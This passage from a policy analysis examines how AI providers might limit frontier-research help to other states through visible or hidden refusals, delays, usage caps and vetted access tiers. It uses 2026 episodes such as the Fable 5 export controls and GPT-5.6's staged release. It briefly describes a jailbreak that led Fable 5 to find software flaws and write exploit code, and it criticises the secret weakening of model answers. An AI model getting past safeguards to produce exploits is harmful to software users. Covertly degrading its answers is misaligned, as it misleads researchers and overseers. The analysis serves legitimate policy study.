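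People who train models were more likely to be affected. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have applied to at least 30 per cent of their requests. They probably send more than average, which would lower the share, but they still had good reason to suspect any bad answer. Some developers were already wary. Goldman recalls that developers complained earlier in the year about changes Anthropic had quietly made to Claude Code, which they blamed for worse results.

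Even some people who accepted the restriction objected to hiding it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the system card, says Anthropic can legitimately keep others from building frontier models with Fable, but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake. Willison welcomed the change and wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether.

Hidden limits can also lead outside researchers to wrong conclusions. A team that tested Fable 5 on pretraining tasks would have measured a weakened model and might have reported that it was bad at AI research. Another team that used it to debug a new training method might have abandoned a good idea. Neither team could have corrected for the limits, because nothing in the results would have shown that the model was weakened.

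When the fallback is visible, researchers can record which model answered and exclude the affected runs, but few runs may remain. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 per cent. The cybersecurity and biology checks probably caused most of these refusals and fallbacks, since the limit on AI research had only just begun to use the same fallback. Outside evaluators would need an exemption to measure what Fable 5 itself can do.

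Visible limits are also preferable under a treaty, because a recipient that has accepted restrictions in exchange for access needs to know whether it is getting the model it was promised. If the provider may secretly weaken answers, the recipient can't tell a permitted restriction from a breach. When refusals are visible, it can count them, dispute the mistaken ones and show inspectors the record.

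## Delayed and tiered access

A provider that can't reliably recognise AI research can set cruder limits on which models a recipient gets, when it gets them, how much it may use them and who may use them. An access tier is a set of such limits. Tiers require fewer judgements about individual requests, but most also affect hospitals and tax offices that do no AI research.

### What each limit restricts

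| Limit | Research input it restricts | What the recipient can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Release after a delay | Labour and know-how from the newest models | Use older models freely |
| A weaker model | Quality of labour, especially in planning experiments | Make many attempts and keep the best |
| Blocked uses | Labour and know-how for the named tasks | Get help that looks like ordinary programming |
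| Usage caps | Quantity of labour, and the provider's compute that runs it | Save the model for the hardest problems |
| Full access for vetted users only | Everything the model supplies, for anyone outside the group | Work through an approved organisation |

None of these limits affects the recipient's own chips. Delays and caps also limit the data available to a recipient that wants to train on the model's answers, because it gets answers from an older model or fewer answers.

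Providers already sell weaker models for commercial reasons. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced three versions: Sol, the strongest, then Terra and Luna. Terra performs about as well as the previous generation at half the price. OpenAI could sell a recipient only Terra and Luna, which would be enough for most office work.

A usage cap has to apply to each person if it is to limit AI researchers' use. Suppose a provider caps a whole country at $500,000 of model time a day, enough for 50,000 office workers to use $10 each. The government could give 500 AI researchers $600 a day each, as much as OpenAI's median researcher used in August, and use only 60 per cent of the cap. A daily limit of $20 a person would not affect the office workers but would cut each researcher's use by 97 per cent. To keep using $600 a day, a researcher would need the allowances of 30 people, so the provider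 would have to tie accounts to real people.

In July, Anthropic capped most subscribers' use of Fable 5 at half of their weekly allowance. After a week, they had to buy credits to use it. A cap that customers can lift by paying would do little to restrain a state.

### How the lead changes

The lead can be measured as the number of months the provider would need, at its current pace, to do the research that separates it from the recipient. If *r* is the recipient's pace divided by the provider's:

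lead after *t* months = starting lead + *t* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose the provider starts 12 months ahead. A recipient that moves at 0.8 times the provider's pace does in a year what the provider does in 9.6 months, so the lead grows to 14.4 months. At 1.1 times the provider's pace, the recipient does 13.2 months' worth in a year and the lead shrinks to 10.8 months, so it would need ten years from the start to catch up.

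Suppose a frontier model raises any organisation's pace by 50 per cent and open-weight models raise it by 20 per cent. Without AI, the provider's pace is 1 and the recipient's is 0.8.

| Who uses what | Provider's pace | Recipient's pace | Ratio | Lead after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 14.4 months |
| Both use the frontier model | 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 14.4 months |
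| The recipient has only open-weight models | 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 16.3 months |
| The recipient has no AI | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 17.6 months |

If access to the frontier model speeds up the developer's and the recipient's research equally, the developer's lead doesn't change. Withholding the model from the recipient adds 1.9 months a year to that lead if the recipient can use open-weight models, and 3.2 months a year if it can't.

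The table uses a starting lead of 12 months, measured at the provider's new pace. If the provider's pace suddenly rises by 50%, research that used to take 12 months takes eight, so a 12-month lead shrinks to eight months without any change in the recipient's research. A government that compares leads from before and after the jump could mistake this for the recipient catching up.

### How long a delay can be

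Under delayed access, the recipient eventually gets every model. How much the delay slows its research depends on how quickly models lose their value and on what the recipient can download in the meantime.

Suppose the newest model multiplies research pace by 1.5, a three-month-old one by 1.35, a six-month-old one by 1.2 and a year-old one by 1.1. These figures are invented. The recipient uses the better of the provider's delayed model and the best open-weight model. The table shows the lead after a year for three possible open-weight lags, again starting from a 12-month lead.

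| Delay | Open-weight lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 months | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| 6 months | 15.4 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 12 months, or no access | 15.4 | 16.3 | 17.0 |

If open-weight models trail the frontier by three months, roughly the lag Raschka measured for the best one in December, a three-month delay protects the provider as well as a complete refusal would. But the recipient gets nothing it couldn't download, so the offer is useless as an inducement. Delays of six or 12 months make it even less attractive.

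With a six-month open-weight lag, a three-month delay is a compromise that gives the provider half of the extra lead it would get from refusing access and the recipient half of the benefit of immediate access. A six-month delay offers no research benefit. A 12-month delay is pointless in all three columns, and would become a compromise only if the open-weight lag exceeded a year, for example because Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models.

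In research, the recipient loses whatever the provider gains from a delay. A delay can help both sides only if models lose less value with age in the recipient's other uses, as in Leicht's example of a new material that takes two years to reach production. Even a hosted model that arrives late would also save a small state the cost of running a large open-weight model itself.

A delay is less attractive if open-weight models lag further behind in research than in other work, as Jaffe and Sherburn's tests suggest. If the lag were three months for office work and eight for experiment planning, a model released after five months would add nothing to the office work the provider wants to support but would still help with the AI research it wants to limit.

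The provider also has to decide when the delay begins. Its own researchers may use a model for weeks or months before release, so a recipient with a three-month delay counted from release could be five months behind them.

### Project Glasswing and the June order

Governments and companies tried most of these limits in 2026, mainly because the new models were good at hacking. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Both combine vetting with a delay to give defenders a head start.

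When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. VKTR, a trade publication, reported that Anthropic also planned a programme for biomedical researchers, who would get a model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. A treaty could use the same design for a recipient's hospitals and utilities, lifting every safeguard except the one on frontier AI development.

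Three days later the US Commerce Department put both models under export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known American use of such powers against a particular frontier model. Anthropic would need a licence to export or re-export the models or transfer them domestically, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer.

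A jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, led to the order. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic found that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. The order was meant as a delay, according to an official who told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

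Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which hindered both ordinary developers and AI researchers.

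The controls lasted 18 days. If the recipient in the example had fallen back on a model as useful as a three-month-old one, its pace would have dropped from 0.8 of the provider's to 0.72. The shutdown would have done almost nothing to limit research uplift, because the provider's lead would have grown by only about an extra day and a half (18 × 0.08).

### GPT-5.6 and the White House's role

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release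 after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to find threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It expected the administration to develop a repeatable procedure under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. According to Scientific American, Trump used the order to ask companies to give the government up to 30 days with new frontier models before release and to help it choose "trusted partners" for early access.

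CNBC reported in July that the White House had gone further and begun to decide which organisations could use new models. Its story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites unnamed sources who said the companies would need explicit approval for each partner. One source said a new programme for fixing software flaws, Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said companies decide their timing and scope.

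The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that companies were by then competing for trusted-partner status without knowing how to qualify.

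A 30-day review alone would slow a recipient's research only slightly. If a one-month-old model multiplies research pace by 1.45, the recipient's lag would grow by about a third of a month more each year than with immediate access. But Axios also reported that the company's own employees would have only limited access to the model during the review. If that limit applied to its researchers, the review would also slow the company's research and offset some of the increase in the recipient's lag. This would be a mild version of Howard's proposal to stop the leading laboratory from using its best model for research.

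### Which measures aimed at research uplift

| Measure | Who imposed it | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing and Daybreak | Anthropic and OpenAI | Cyber defence |
| Fable 5's cyber and biology filters | Anthropic | Cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| Fable 5's distillation filter | Anthropic | Copying the model through its answers |
| Fable 5's limits on frontier development | Anthropic | Research uplift |
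| June export controls | Commerce Department | Cyber risk |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Security threats, chiefly cyber |
| Gold Eagle and the August framework | White House | Cyber risk and national security |

Only Anthropic's limits on frontier development directly targeted research uplift, and Anthropic imposed them on its own product. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.6 described filters for cyber and biology misuse but none for AI research. From July, a customer whose request Fable 5 refused could therefore have sent the same request to GPT-5.6 Sol. To be effective, an agreement that limits research help would have to bind every provider with a comparable model.

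The government's tests could also miss the models that matter most for research. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, another law firm's summary, a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Hacking and AI research both draw on programming skill, so the best models will often be good at both. But a developer could train a model that is excellent at planning experiments and mediocre at hacking, and that model might not need review.

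### Enforcing a tier

Limits based on nationality are especially hard to enforce. Greenberg Traurig points out that people reach a model through internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents as well as by logging in. An American firm's coding assistant might forward a request from an engineer in Toronto under the firm's account, and the provider would see only an American customer. Some software also switches to the newest model automatically, so a firm could break the rule without choosing to use that model.

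Vetting is imperfect too. Ferren, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites reports that unauthorised people had used restricted models as one reason the White House changed course in June. A delay that applies to everyone is the easiest limit to enforce, because the provider doesn't offer the model. Enforcement becomes harder once some customers have the model and others are waiting, since any early customer could resell its access.

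Leaked access matters less for research uplift than for cyber risk. One stolen session might be enough to find a flaw in a power company's software. AI research needs many people using a model heavily for months, so a rival that secretly got access for a tenth of its researchers would get roughly a tenth of the uplift. Heavy use from a small group of accounts is also easier to notice. The exception is know-how, because one person with an account could learn a training method and share it with everyone else.

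A state that has signed an agreement could help enforce it by issuing the accounts, certifying who uses them and accepting penalties if a laboratory uses a hospital's login. The provider could also look for signs of forbidden research in the recipient's data centres. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean that a chip is being used for an unreported training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about what the chip is doing.

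### Where allies stood

The June order applied equally to engineers from allied and rival countries. When access returned, allies also had to wait longer than American organisations. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Glasswing's international partners, and in August Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

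This is a poor model for the bargain, because an ally can't value a tier without knowing the conditions for staying in it. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that leaders at the June G7 summit talked of "tech sovereignty" but knew they could not rely on homegrown AI alone. They would probably prefer a guaranteed lower tier to a higher one that might disappear suddenly, at least for hospitals and power grids. For cyber defence, a guaranteed but outdated model could be worse than an unreliable new one.

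### Evidence for changing a tier

The government recalled Fable 5 because of one jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far they take a user beyond existing tools;
- how many different tasks they unlock;
- how little effort it takes to turn them into an attack;
- how easily someone else could find them.

Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, though it reports that government testers agreed its safeguards were very strong.

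The first two criteria also apply to AI research, where the first becomes marginal uplift. A way around Fable 5's limits on frontier development would matter if it unlocked a whole training project, but not if it produced one kernel that an open-weight model could also write.

Good reasons to loosen a tier would include an open-weight model that plans experiments as well as the restricted one, or trials in which the restricted model hardly speeds up the recipient's teams. Reasons to tighten it would include a new model that greatly speeds up the provider's own research, unexplained activity on the recipient's chips, or accounts at a ministry that suddenly use as much model time as an AI laboratory. A higher score on a general benchmark would be weak evidence for either change.

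Delays are the easiest limit to adjust by rule. A provider could set the delay at half the open-weight lag on research tests and remeasure the lag every three months. The delay would shorten when a strong open-weight model came out and lengthen if open releases became rare. The two sides could publish the rule but keep the test questions private so developers couldn't train on them.

The recipient also needs a way to object. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, wants Congress to let the president restrict models temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Neither proposal covers foreign governments, so a treaty would need its own panel to hear disputes.

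A serious cyber threat may justify cutting off access overnight, but research uplift builds up slowly enough for the provider to give notice. In the example, a recipient with full access moves at 0.8 of the provider's pace, and one with only open-weight models moves at 0.64. If the provider gave 60 days' notice before withdrawing the model, the delay would shorten its lead by about ten days (60 × 0.16). The loss would be somewhat larger if the recipient rushed to use the model before the deadline.
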